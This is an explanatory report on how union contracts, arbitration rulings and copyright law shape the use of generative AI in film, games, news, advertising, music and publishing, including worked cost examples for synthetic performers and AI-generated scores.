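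The studios accepted a process of notice, bargaining and arbitration for using a synthetic performer in any role that a human would otherwise play. In arbitration, a neutral person hears both sides and decides whether the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the picture. Damages may exceed the wage the producer avoided paying. Talent agents describe the schedule as strict, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month.

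TheWrap reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but it does require a synthetic performer to be better than both a live actor and a digital replica of one. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human will have to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor couldn't perform it.

Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction" in capability between replicas and synthetics. If that is right, the synthetic's remaining advantage is usually that it costs less and needs no individual's permission. The effect of the clause then depends on whether saving money counts as value. The words "to the motion picture" suggest that it doesn't, because a saving benefits the producer without changing the picture. A producer could reply that the saving paid for extra scenes. An arbitrator who accepted that argument would allow almost any synthetic, while one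 who rejected it would allow little beyond characters who are themselves artificial, one of the uses Crabtree-Ireland mentions.

### An illustration of the arbitration risk

In a hypothetical budget, an actor would cost $50,000 for a role and a synthetic performer $5,000, but the month of notice and bargaining would delay the production at a cost of $20,000. The example assumes damages of 1.5 times the actor's wage, or $75,000, if the producer goes ahead and loses in arbitration. The film contract sets no such multiple. The advertising contract requires a payment of 1.5 session fees when a synthetic performer appears beside a human one, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

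If *p* is the producer's chance of losing, the synthetic's expected cost is $5,000 + $20,000 + $75,000*p*. This equals the actor's $50,000 when *p* is one third, so above that chance the synthetic no longer pays. More generally, with wage *w*, synthetic cost *s*, delay cost *d* and damages of *m* times the wage, the break-even chance is

*p*\* = (*w* − *s* − *d*) / (*mw*).

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

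| Illustrative case | Chance of losing at which the synthetic stops paying |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 33% |
| Producer gives notice early, so there is no delay cost | 60% |
| Damages of three times the wage | 17% |
| Role pays $25,000 | 0% |
| Role pays $500,000 | 63% |

The delay costs the same whatever the role pays, so the procedure gives modestly paid actors the most protection. For a role that pays $25,000, the delay alone cancels the saving. A producer can weaken this protection by planning ahead, as studios do for every other kind of clearance, or perhaps by bargaining over several roles at once.

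The tax the studios refused would have raised the cost of a synthetic performer to $55,000, always more than the cost of an actor, so only a producer who wanted a synthetic for its own sake would have used one. Under the arbitration procedure, a producer can still save money by using a synthetic, but the expected cost exceeds $55,000 once the chance of losing passes 40%. If arbitrators turn out to be strict, the studios will have accepted something harsher than the tax they turned down.

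Most disputes would probably end in a settlement. A producer who puts the chance of losing at 20% expects to lose $15,000 in arbitration and could offer the union that amount and still save $10,000. Such a payment would be a small Tilly tax, negotiated case by case. The calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which would make producers more cautious. In 2026, producers also had little basis for estimating *p*, and Crabtree-Ireland regards that uncertainty as a deterrent in itself. That uncertainty would fade after a few published awards, as producers learned which arguments succeed.

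### Directors control the footage, however much of it there is

The directors reached agreement on 9 June 2026, and the DGA (2026) announced ratification on 26 June. The new contract renews the 2023 rule that a person must do a director's work and adds terms on authority over AI-generated images. According to the guild's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2025), employers previously had to consult the director before using generative AI in a picture's creative elements. That rule did not require them to accept the director's view.

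The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) tells directors that "footage is footage" and that they direct it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Directors' established rights now clearly extend to generated scenes. For instance, only one director may work on a picture, and that person must give all notes to cast and crew. A studio would have trouble handing a battle sequence to an AI supplier and presenting the director with the result.

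These terms don't limit how much footage a production generates. A director who likes the tools may use them heavily, while one who hates them can make it very inconvenient for the studio to use them. The guild also represents assistant directors and other members of the director's team, whose jobs depend on shooting days. The director's control over generated footage does little to help them if that footage replaces those days. They may benefit more from the employer-funded training programme that the DGA (2026) lists among its gains. The agreement also makes employers disclose more about their use of generative AI and about licences to train commercial systems on directors' work, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis.

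### Crews and post-production

Crew contracts regulate how employers introduce AI more than whether they can. IATSE's 2024 agreement, which covers trades such as camera operators, editors and set builders, lets employers require workers to use AI tools, but forbids them to make a worker provide prompts in a way that displaces another worker covered by the contract. The Animation Guild's agreement gives artists notice and a chance to discuss it when a studio requires them to use generative AI, but the studio makes the decision.

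Neither agreement has anything like the "significant additional value" test. If an editor's software takes over half an assistant's tasks, the studio doesn't have to show that the film is better for it. Many visual effects artists have no union contract, and studios send much of their effects work to companies abroad, where the American agreements do not apply. A studio that generates a historical city instead of building a set may therefore need the director's cooperation, but it doesn't have to bargain with the carpenters over that decision.

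Generated crowds, which Netflix's partners already use, are a borderline case. A producer may see a generated army as a visual effect, while the union may see it as replacing a few hundred background actors. The test depends on what would have happened without AI, and a producer can say that it would not have hired the actors anyway.

### Do the clauses bind?

SAG-AFTRA's leaders believe that the rules will keep synthetics, in Crabtree-Ireland's words, "the exception in our industry instead of the rule". This view is most convincing where a clause requires studios to pay or get consent for something they already want to do. Studios must pay full rates for a rewrite of a machine's script, for example, and a new minimum for independently created replicas. From July 2027, actors will also be able to refuse some AI dubbing that they could not refuse before. The synthetic clause adds a month,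 an uncertain test and a penalty with no fixed limit, which should be enough to deter a producer who only wants to save money on a small part.

Critics inside the union expect studios to keep testing the vague standard until it no longer restrains them. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who ran for the union's presidency in 2025, told the Miami Herald that the contract "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers". He has a point about the form of the deal, because a studio that wants a synthetic performer now has a procedure to follow, with a rough timetable and an adjudicator at the end, and the union can't strike over the outcome. Lawyers can plan for that much more easily than for an open dispute. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at the firm Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the arrangement allows discussion "in real time on real projects" and helps prepare for firmer terms next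 time.

The ratification vote is weak evidence of members' opinions. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports a turnout of 19.25%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes. Members were also voting on pay, residuals and a long-awaited merger of two pension plans, so some who disliked the AI terms may have voted yes anyway.

The studios' account of the talks suggests that the synthetic clause has had less effect than either side claims. If their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical in May 2026, then the 2023 duty to notify and bargain had prevented very little, and either weak tools or audiences' likely dislike of artificial actors was the greater obstacle. The clause may start to limit studios before 2030, particularly in short vertical dramas made for phones, where they have agreed only to discuss terms if they begin producing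 them on more than an experimental basis.

Studios already use generative AI in crew departments, and the crews' contracts expire on 31 July 2027, almost three years before the writers, actors and directors can bargain again. IATSE and the Animation Guild will therefore negotiate with better evidence of what AI does to their jobs than the actors had, but with no prospect of striking alongside the writers and actors, whose 2023 strikes shut down production.

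## What have unions in games, newsrooms and advertising won?

Unions outside Hollywood cover a smaller part of the workforce, and most of their AI rules date from 2023 or later. Some have already been tested in ways the film clauses have not. Video game companies faced a strike of almost eleven months over AI terms, and an arbitrator has ruled against a news publisher for ignoring a newsroom's AI clause.

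### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's game performers went on strike in July 2024 and returned to work in June 2025. Their contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, covers voice acting and performance capture, in which cameras and sensors record an actor's body and face so that animators can transfer the movements to a character. Much of the dispute concerned movement work, such as a stunt performer's fall from a wall, which players will hardly ever recognise as a particular person's, though they may recognise an actor's voice.

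SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) sets out the differences that remained. The companies had agreed to protect replicas built mainly from an actor's work under the games contract. For replicas built from other material, such as a film, they proposed protecting the actor only if four conditions were all met: the actor had done recent union work, the company had used certain kinds of source material, the output was of certain kinds, and the result was recognisable by voice or, in live action, by face. As the union read this proposal, a company could use an actor's television scenes to generate facial expressions or movement for a game character and owe the actor nothing.

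The union and the companies also disagreed about pay. The union accepted a rate for generated speech of one minimum session payment for each 300 lines or part of 300, with lines averaging ten words. The companies also wanted the option of paying a flat fee, at least six times the minimum, for unlimited use over three years. The minimum flat fee would buy 1,800 lines at the per-line rate. It looks generous for most performers, who work fewer than about seven sessions on a game. But the union pointed out that companies would choose when to offer it, paying by the line for small parts and offering the flat fee to leads who might otherwise have worked 40 sessions. The companies replied that some uses are hard to track. The union accepted this for speech generated live during play, but not for scripted dialogue, which companies already count.

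A third sticking point was the use of replicas during strikes. Under the companies' offer, an actor who wanted to stop the use of a replica during a strike would first have had to repay part of the fee. The companies changed their position within a week. Their *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), dated 9 May in SAG-AFTRA's copy, would let them finish material they had already paid for, apparently in place of the repayment. The numbering of its clauses suggests that the companies had also dropped the six-times buyout.

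SAG-AFTRA members ratified the Interactive Media Agreement by 95.04%, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025), and it runs to 31 October 2028. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's reading of the full text, employers must get specific written consent, usually separately for each game. They must also pay for generated speech by the line and, within 90 days of release, report how they used a replica. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike. Ordinary tools such as noise reduction and character rigging need no consent or extra pay.

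GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reports a separate minimum of 7.5 times scale for live generated speech, equal to the per-line price of 2,250 lines. If 10,000 players each heard one new line from a character, the per-line rate would require 34 session payments, so the flat minimum is much cheaper for popular games. It can cost small games more than the per-line rate would, because they may never generate 2,250 lines.

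Performance capture actors seem to have gained less than voice actors. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a protected visual replica as one that makes new "scripted cinematic content", which leaves out most of the running, fighting and falling that players see between story scenes. The May proposals from both sides included a partial remedy, a one-off payment of 125 to 135% of scale per session when a company reuses captured movement in another game. Companies need consent for replicas made from outside material, including those made by prompting a system with the performer's name, but can bargain the price freely, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025). The union had warned in May that a company could prompt with a character's name instead.

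Production continued in the meantime. A developer could hire union actors by signing SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, which covers one named game and has its own AI terms. After nine months, SAG-AFTRA (2025) counted more than 195 games on this agreement or the union's contract for smaller budgets. Smaller developers evidently found the AI terms acceptable, though many may never have intended to use a replica, in which case the terms wouldn't have affected their plans.

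Other companies hired different actors. Two English-language performers in *Zenless Zone Zero*, a Chinese game made without a union contract, said in early 2025 that the publisher had replaced them after they refused to work without the interim terms. The strike's effect on release dates is harder to judge, because large games often run late. Generated voices did not replace the strikers on a large scale, which is consistent with the view that the technology was not ready.

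### Developers bargain over effects

Artists, programmers and testers have a different union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which has organised thousands of workers at Microsoft's game studios since the company promised to stay neutral in union votes. The first AI terms came in late 2023 at ZeniMax, which makes *Fallout* and *The Elder Scrolls*. The company must give notice when AI may affect members' work and bargain over the impact if the union asks, according to CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organise tech and games workers. ZeniMax also accepted six principles, including fairness and transparency, which would be hard to enforce on their own.

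Nearly 1,900 workers at Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, ratified their first contracts in September 2026 after two years of talks. PocketGamer.biz's *Blizzard developers ratify first union contract with Microsoft* reports that the contracts require people to control and review AI tools, and require the company to bargain over any material effect on members' work before introducing a tool.

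Blizzard's unions can bargain over the effects of an AI tool, such as retraining, workloads or severance, but they can't stop the company from adopting it once it has bargained. The layoff protections, which don't mention AI, may be more valuable. Blizzard must give 60 days' notice of a layoff or pay instead, and laid-off workers have 14 months to claim open jobs across the company's union groups, a right that CWA calls an industry first. Workers don't have to prove that AI caused the layoff, which would be difficult in a year when Microsoft's games division announced 3,200 job cuts, as GamesBeat's *Blizzard Entertainment workers ratify first union contracts with CWA* notes.

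### Newsroom clauses and the Politico case

Newsroom AI clauses usually require publishers to warn the union about AI use and to have a person check the output. Some also protect jobs and pay. In 2024 the union at Ziff Davis, the publisher of *Mashable* and *PCMag*, won a promise that no member would lose their job or base pay because of generative AI. But a publisher that loses readers to AI search can still cut staff for lack of revenue, without replacing any reporters with software.

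Politico's contract, ratified in 2024, has the more common kind of clause. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect members' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The company then launched two products without giving that notice. "Live Summaries" put machine-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations*, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and that the company removed errors without its usual corrections. Report Builder, launched in March 2025, produced policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers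 and cited articles by named journalists.

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that both products broke the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), nobody had edited the summaries, which were outside the newsroom's normal publishing system, and the reports contained "glaring errors" that no editor had reviewed. The union had received no notice of either product and no chance to bargain. This account comes from the winning side, and the trade press report, Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025), also relies on the union for the findings. But the arbitrator himself wrote, fairly bluntly, that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

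The ruling left the remedy to negotiation, which took several more months. Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The clause delayed neither launch, although the case is often described as a union stopping AI. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the ruling came 15 months later. By then the summaries had long since served their purpose, and Report Builder had been on sale for eight months. The clause did make it riskier to launch the same way again, at Politico and perhaps at other publishers with similar contracts, but one arbitrator's decision doesn't bind the next.

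The ruling does not prevent Politico from building a better tool. If the company gives 60 days' notice, bargains and puts an editor in charge, it will have met the terms it broke. But an editor's time is expensive, and a product that appeals to people because it writes reports on demand may not survive if they have to wait for an editor. The errors also matter to the question of what slowed adoption. If the reports had been accurate, the union could still have complained about the lack of notice, but the case for switching the tool off would have been much weaker.

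### Advertisers agreed to a price

Advertising is the only one of these three industries in which a union has set a price for synthetic performers, and the union did so without a strike. The 2025 Commercials Contracts, one for screen and one for audio, run until 31 March 2028. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reports that 96.90% of voters approved them.

An advertiser pays more in fees for an actor's digital replica than for the actor. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), a summary by the advertisers' negotiators, gives the minimum as 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica does what the performer would otherwise have done in person. The advertiser also owes the usual fees for running the commercial and for holding the right to run it. Any saving has to come from the studio, crew and travel the advertiser no longer needs,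 though it could still be large for a campaign with many versions.

An advertiser can get a performer's consent in advance to use their replica in future adverts only if those adverts are for the same product line. The advertiser must destroy the replica when the last advert using it expires, unless the performer agrees otherwise (SAG-AFTRA, *2025 Commercials Contracts*, 2025). Using performers' data to train AI also requires consent. An advertiser who hires 45 registered extras may fill the rest of a crowd with anyone, but replicas don't count towards the 45, according to the contract text published by SAG-AFTRA (2025).

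If a synthetic performer appears beside a human principal, the advertiser pays 1.5 session fees, plus the benefit contributions and any use and holding fees that a person would have earned. The money goes to the union's pension and health funds, according to ILN IP Insider. The payment is higher than an actor's wage and is very similar to the "Tilly tax" that the film studios refused a year later.

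The exception is an advert with no humans in it, for which the advertiser and the union only have to negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any", as Marcus and colleagues put it. SAG-AFTRA's claim that the contracts remove the economic advantage of synthetic performers is true of mixed casts, but an advertiser who replaces the last human performer goes from a fixed price to a negotiable one that could be zero. ILN IP Insider reports a further condition, that saving money must not be the main motive. The union could rely on it, though proving an advertiser's motive would be harder than counting session fees.

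### Why most songwriters and authors can't bargain

American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees. Novelists and most songwriters are legally independent businesses that sell or license rights, and if they jointly set a minimum price they risk breaking antitrust law. Film writers avoid this problem because the studio employs them and owns the script. A novelist who keeps the copyright has a more valuable asset than a film writer does, but no right to bargain collectively over it. The Authors Guild can publish model clauses on AI and advise members to insist on them, but it can't call a strike against a publisher that refuses.

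SAG-AFTRA represents singers as well as actors, and its 2024 agreement with the major record labels reserves the word "artist" for humans and requires consent and minimum pay before a label releases a recording with a replica of a singer's voice. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents session and orchestral players, won its first AI protections from the film studios in the same year. These terms help performers hired by a label or studio, but they do little for songwriters whose melodies end up in a training set, or for singers who release music independently and have no employer to bargain with.

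### What union coverage predicts

Coverage is hard to measure, and the table gives rough estimates of who has enforceable AI terms.

| Industry | Who has union AI terms | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | Writers, actors, directors and crews at the major studios | Most of that work, but little visual effects work |
| News | Newsrooms whose contracts include an AI clause | At most about one in six US journalists |
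| Games | Performers at companies that signed; about 2,300 Microsoft developers | Around 2% of US developers |
| Advertising | Performers in adverts by companies that signed | Unknown |
| Music | Singers at major labels, session players | Few songwriters or independent artists |
| Books | Almost no authors | Close to zero |

The news figure comes from a 2022 Pew survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. It includes all union members, whether or not their contracts mention AI. The games figure assumes that American game companies employ roughly 100,000 people.

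These shares limit how much unions can have directly slowed AI use in each industry. If the clauses stopped every covered use and no work moved elsewhere, AI use would fall in proportion to the share of work under union terms. With a sixth of the work covered, for example, use would fall from 30% to 25%. In games the effect on developers would be less than one percentage point, so dislike of the tools, company policy or the tools' own limits must account for nearly all of the 64% of people in GDC's survey who didn't use generative AI at work.

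Limited evidence from newspapers suggests that unionised staff use AI less. At the three national papers that Russell and colleagues examined, guest opinion writers, who are not unionised, used AI more than the unionised newsroom staff. But newsroom rules and reputation could explain that gap on their own, and Politico's management published machine-written text despite a union contract. A fairer test would run the same detector on papers of similar size with and without a union.

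Book authors, by contrast, have almost no collective protection, so if unions were the main thing slowing AI uptake, publishing should have adopted it faster than film. The evidence on authors' use is too poor to say whether it has, and individual publishing contracts may give authors some of the protection that unions provide elsewhere.

There is also little evidence that work is moving outside union contracts, though companies have a clear incentive to move it. The games companies that signed interim terms kept their union actors, while the publisher of *Zenless Zone Zero* could replace its actors because no union contract covered the game. Advertising should give the clearest answer by 2028. The Commercials Contracts bind only companies that signed them or authorised others to bargain on their behalf, and any other advertiser can use a synthetic performer for the price of the software.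 If fully synthetic adverts become common among those other advertisers but stay rare among signatories selling similar products, the contracts will have shifted synthetic work to companies they don't cover more than they slowed its spread.

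## Who owns a work that a machine helped make?

An advertiser outside the union contracts can generate a synthetic performer for the price of the software, but it might not own the result in the United States. Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a work. A streaming service that buys a film pays mostly for the right to stop others from showing it. If nobody owns the copyright, the producer can still charge for delivering the file, but anyone who obtains a copy can sell it too.

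AI output carries two legal risks. Nobody may own it, because no human wrote or drew it, or it may resemble an existing work closely enough for that work's owner to sue. The industry's contracts and insurance deal mostly with the second risk and do much less for a producer whose film nobody owns.

### What American copyright covers

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the extreme case, naming his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author of a picture and claiming no human contribution. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That left the ruling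 in place but did not make it binding on courts nationwide. The appeals court also expressly left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool (IP & Media Law Updates, *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026).

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not make the user an author. It compared the user to a client who describes a sculpture to a sculptor. The client supplies ideas, and copyright covers only the expression of ideas.

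The US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image included the cat and the pipe but left out the detailed wood the prompt also requested, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. In its view, revising a prompt hundreds of times is only rolling the dice again, and American copyright doesn't reward effort.

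A person can own human work that remains visible in an AI system's output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the image, but the registration covers only what came from the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, and not the realistic lips or the lighting.

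People can hold copyright in how they select and arrange generated material. In one case, the US Copyright Office found that copyright in a comic book covered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Midjourney generated. The office has also said that a film with AI-generated effects or background art is copyrightable as a whole, even if the effects and art are not copyrightable separately.

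By January 2025, the US Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material. Applicants must disclose this material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and describe what the human author contributed. Registration matters in a dispute because American owners generally have to apply for it before they can sue.

### How many choices make an author?

Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and then revised the image in Photoshop. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He sued after the Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, so the office is holding AI users to a stricter standard. The government replied that the software made the expressive choices. It also said that Allen could have registered his Photoshop changes if he had given up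 any claim to the rest, but he refused. The court had not ruled by 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have a stronger case. He had software repaint his own photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The office refused registration because the photograph, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, was not clearly visible in the result. A win for either man might change less than creators hope. IP & Media Law Updates notes that the court might only order the office to examine the facts of each work more closely.

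The American rule also depends on what the tools can do. The U.S. Copyright Office said it might reach a different conclusion if prompts could control the details of an output, and it already treats tools for editing chosen regions of an image more favourably than prompts alone. But it also said software that automatically rewrites prompts could weaken users' claims. Better models may therefore make generated work easier or harder to own, depending on whether they follow instructions more exactly or determine more of the output themselves.

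### Other countries draw the line elsewhere

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found that a man was the author of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, which the court regarded as his own intellectual achievement. Allen had used about four times as many prompts without success. The Chinese ruling doesn't bind other courts. Japan's official guidelines also count the number of attempts and the user's choice among outputs as evidence of authorship, while the American office gives neither any weight by itself.

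In early 2025, the US Copyright Office described a British statute, older than generative AI, that protects works a computer generates without a human author and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. India accepts that AI-generated work can have copyright but requires the application to name a human author. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that India's copyright office rejected an application naming Thaler's DABUS system as the author after Thaler refused to change it.

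These differences help a studio that sells only at home. A British producer who wants American buyers would probably also need to meet the American test, since those buyers want to be able to stop copying in the United States. Works made for export therefore tend to follow the rules of the strictest large market.

### Following the paperwork

A film's chain of title usually starts with the rights to any book it is based on, followed by contracts in which the writer, director, composer and others transfer their work to the producer. It also includes permission for artworks that appear on screen. Netflix's makeover programme *Queer Eye*, for example, obtained a release for each T-shirt that one artist made for a presenter to wear, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Concannon v. LEGO Systems, Inc.* (2026).

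Generated material leaves a gap in this chain of ownership. A studio normally owns its employees' drawings as "works made for hire", but the U.S. Copyright Office says AI systems cannot produce such works, partly because they can't enter into contracts. The producer has only the software company's terms of service to rely on. OpenAI, for instance, assigns users whatever rights it has in the output, "if any".

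Distributors and streaming services set delivery requirements, which list what the producer must hand over before the final payment. Besides the picture and sound files, the list usually includes the chain of title and proof of errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims that the film infringes someone's rights, invades their privacy or defames them. Before selling a policy, the insurer asks how the producer cleared the script, title, music and visible artwork. If the producer leaves generated material out of the answers, the insurer may refuse to pay a later claim.

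Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend, and insurance exists largely to pay the lawyers in such cases. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to copy his artwork for the covers of Sandra Brown's thrillers. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the claims for now because the artist had not shown that the covers were similar enough to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

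Several AI companies indemnify their business customers. Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI all began doing so in 2023. If someone sues a customer over the output, the AI company pays for the defence and any damages, subject to conditions. Microsoft, for example, covers only customers who use the filters built into its products. Neither an indemnity nor ordinary errors-and-omissions insurance pays a producer whose uncopyrightable score turns up in a competitor's film, because nobody has sued the producer. The producer can't sue the competitor for infringement either, since the score has no copyright to infringe.

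Individual creators carry the same risks through warranties, the promises they make in their contracts. A novelist who promises that a book is original usually also agrees to cover the publisher's losses if it isn't. An author who generates three chapters without telling the publisher may have broken that promise even if the chapters copy nobody. A film composer usually transfers the copyright in the score to the producer, but can't do so if the score was generated and has no copyright. Composers can also lose royalties on generated music. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect performance royalties in the United States and Canada, announced in October 2025 that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not wholly generated ones.

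### What Netflix lets its partners do

Netflix requires its partners to report any planned use of generative AI. Under its guidance, moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups usually need no written approval, according to Cineuropa. But the material must not recreate identifiable features of works that the production doesn't own, and partners should use secure business versions of the tools where possible, TVBEurope reports.

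Temporary material needs no separate approval because Netflix never has to own it. An artist can generate fifty versions of a castle and paint the chosen one, and the production owns that painting like any other. Netflix requires written approval for generated material in the finished programme and for changes to a character or performance, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. Netflix also wants partners to avoid fabricated scenes that viewers could mistake for real events.

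The limits on performances in these rules reflect union contracts and actors' consent, and the ban on tools that train on production data keeps unreleased material private. Ownership probably explains much of the caution about main characters, which always need written approval. A studio earns money from a successful character through sequels, toys and games, which depend on stopping others from using the character. A generated background crowd has almost no value outside its scene.

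The system relies on partners' honesty. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, Lezama, a copyright litigator, said that the guidance can reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk but will work only if partners comply. For example, an effects supplier could hire a freelancer with a private subscription to a tool Netflix has never heard of.

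### A ten-minute animation

Suppose a small American studio makes a ten-minute animated film. A screenwriter writes the script, animators draw the characters by hand, and a human editor puts the film together. The studio generates the backgrounds and the score from text prompts and uses them unchanged.

| Part | What American copyright covers | What a rival could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | The drawings and their animation | Only the general idea, such as a nervous fox who drives a bus |
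| Script | The dialogue and the detailed story | Only the premise and themes |
| Backgrounds | Nothing in the individual images | Any background, without the characters |
| Score | Nothing in the melody or the recording | All of it, even for an advert |
| Finished film | The human parts, and the choice and arrangement of all the parts | Only the generated parts, taken out of the film |

The studio can still sell the film, because a rival who uploads all of it would infringe the copyright in the characters, script and editing. But it can't promise a buyer exclusive use of the music. If it registers the film, it must disclose the generated backgrounds and score. Registration records are public, so a rival could check them to learn what is free to take.

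Small changes in method would let the studio own more of the work. If an artist sketched each background and the software only coloured it, copyright would cover whatever parts of the sketch remained visible. If a composer wrote the main tune and the software arranged it for orchestra, the studio could own the tune.

Whether a studio should hire a composer can depend on how much owning the music is worth. Suppose a composer charges $6,000 and a generated score costs $200. If both would serve the film equally well, owning the music has to be worth at least $5,800 to justify hiring the composer. For a film that will play at a few festivals, it probably isn't. If the film is a pilot with a 5% chance of becoming a series, and the theme would then earn $150,000, ownership is worth $7,500 on average, so the composer is the better choice. The law therefore leads the studio to use AI for the parts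 it expects to use only once.

### Does doubt about ownership slow adoption?

The software industry's experience suggests that uncertain ownership alone does not stop an industry from adopting AI. Copyright underpins software licences, company valuations and mergers, and the American requirement of human authorship applies to code too. Yet Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in 2026, up from 25% in 2024, as Guadamuz (2026) notes in *AI has no copyright?*.

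Software companies can protect themselves in other ways, though, by keeping source code secret and running the program on their own servers, so customers never receive a copy. A film or a song has to be seen or heard to earn anything, and by then anyone can copy it. Software therefore shows that firms will accept doubtful copyright when secrecy and contracts can replace it, but film studios and record labels can't easily rely on those substitutes.

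Online creators can also do without ownership if they earn money from attention. Guadamuz describes viewers who threatened to "steal" characters from popular AI videos because they believed nobody owned them. He notes that many of the videos' creators don't care, since copies bring them more engagement. The viewers may also be wrong about the law, because many of these characters probably began as traditional artwork that the creators later animated with AI.

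The evidence suggests that film companies limit generative AI to certain kinds of work rather than avoid it. Netflix's partners used it in hundreds of titles, but much of that work was in planning or in shots with little value outside the programme. Netflix does put such material on screen, including 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*, but viewers watch a documentary's battle scenes as part of the series, and Netflix has little need to sell them separately. British animation firms follow the same pattern, mostly using the tools for early concepts, though they must also consider clients' bans.

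Doubt about ownership therefore seems to limit how deeply studios use generative AI more than how widely. But weak tools would have much the same effect, because concept sketches and background shots are also where mistakes matter least. A ruling for Allen that accepted prompting as authorship would help separate the two explanations, because it would immediately change the law but not the software. If studios then began to generate main characters within a few months, doubt about ownership had been holding them back.

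## Did copyright lawsuits and licences hold AI back or let it in?

A producer who uses a generated score may find that nobody owns it and that the company behind the generator copied other people's music to build it. To train a model, a developer buys, downloads or scrapes files, stores copies of them, converts them into numbers and adjusts the model until it predicts the material well. The finished model mostly holds statistical patterns, though it can sometimes closely reproduce a lyric or a cartoon character. Copyright owners can object to how the developer got the copies, to the training or to the output, and their choice has shaped the lawsuits and the deals that ended some of them.

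AI developers in the United States rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. When they consider purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it makes something new instead of a substitute. Developers and copyright holders disagree about what counts as market harm. A model trained on thrillers may never reproduce one, but it could produce thousands of competing thrillers, and the authors might also have lost a fee they could have charged the developer for a licence.

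### Fair use in late 2026

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found within days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use. William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Vince Chhabria, much less comfortably, in a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta. According to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, Chhabria found the use so transformative that the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. But he also thought that a flood of competing machine-written works could cause such harm, and that unlicensed training would often be unlawful.

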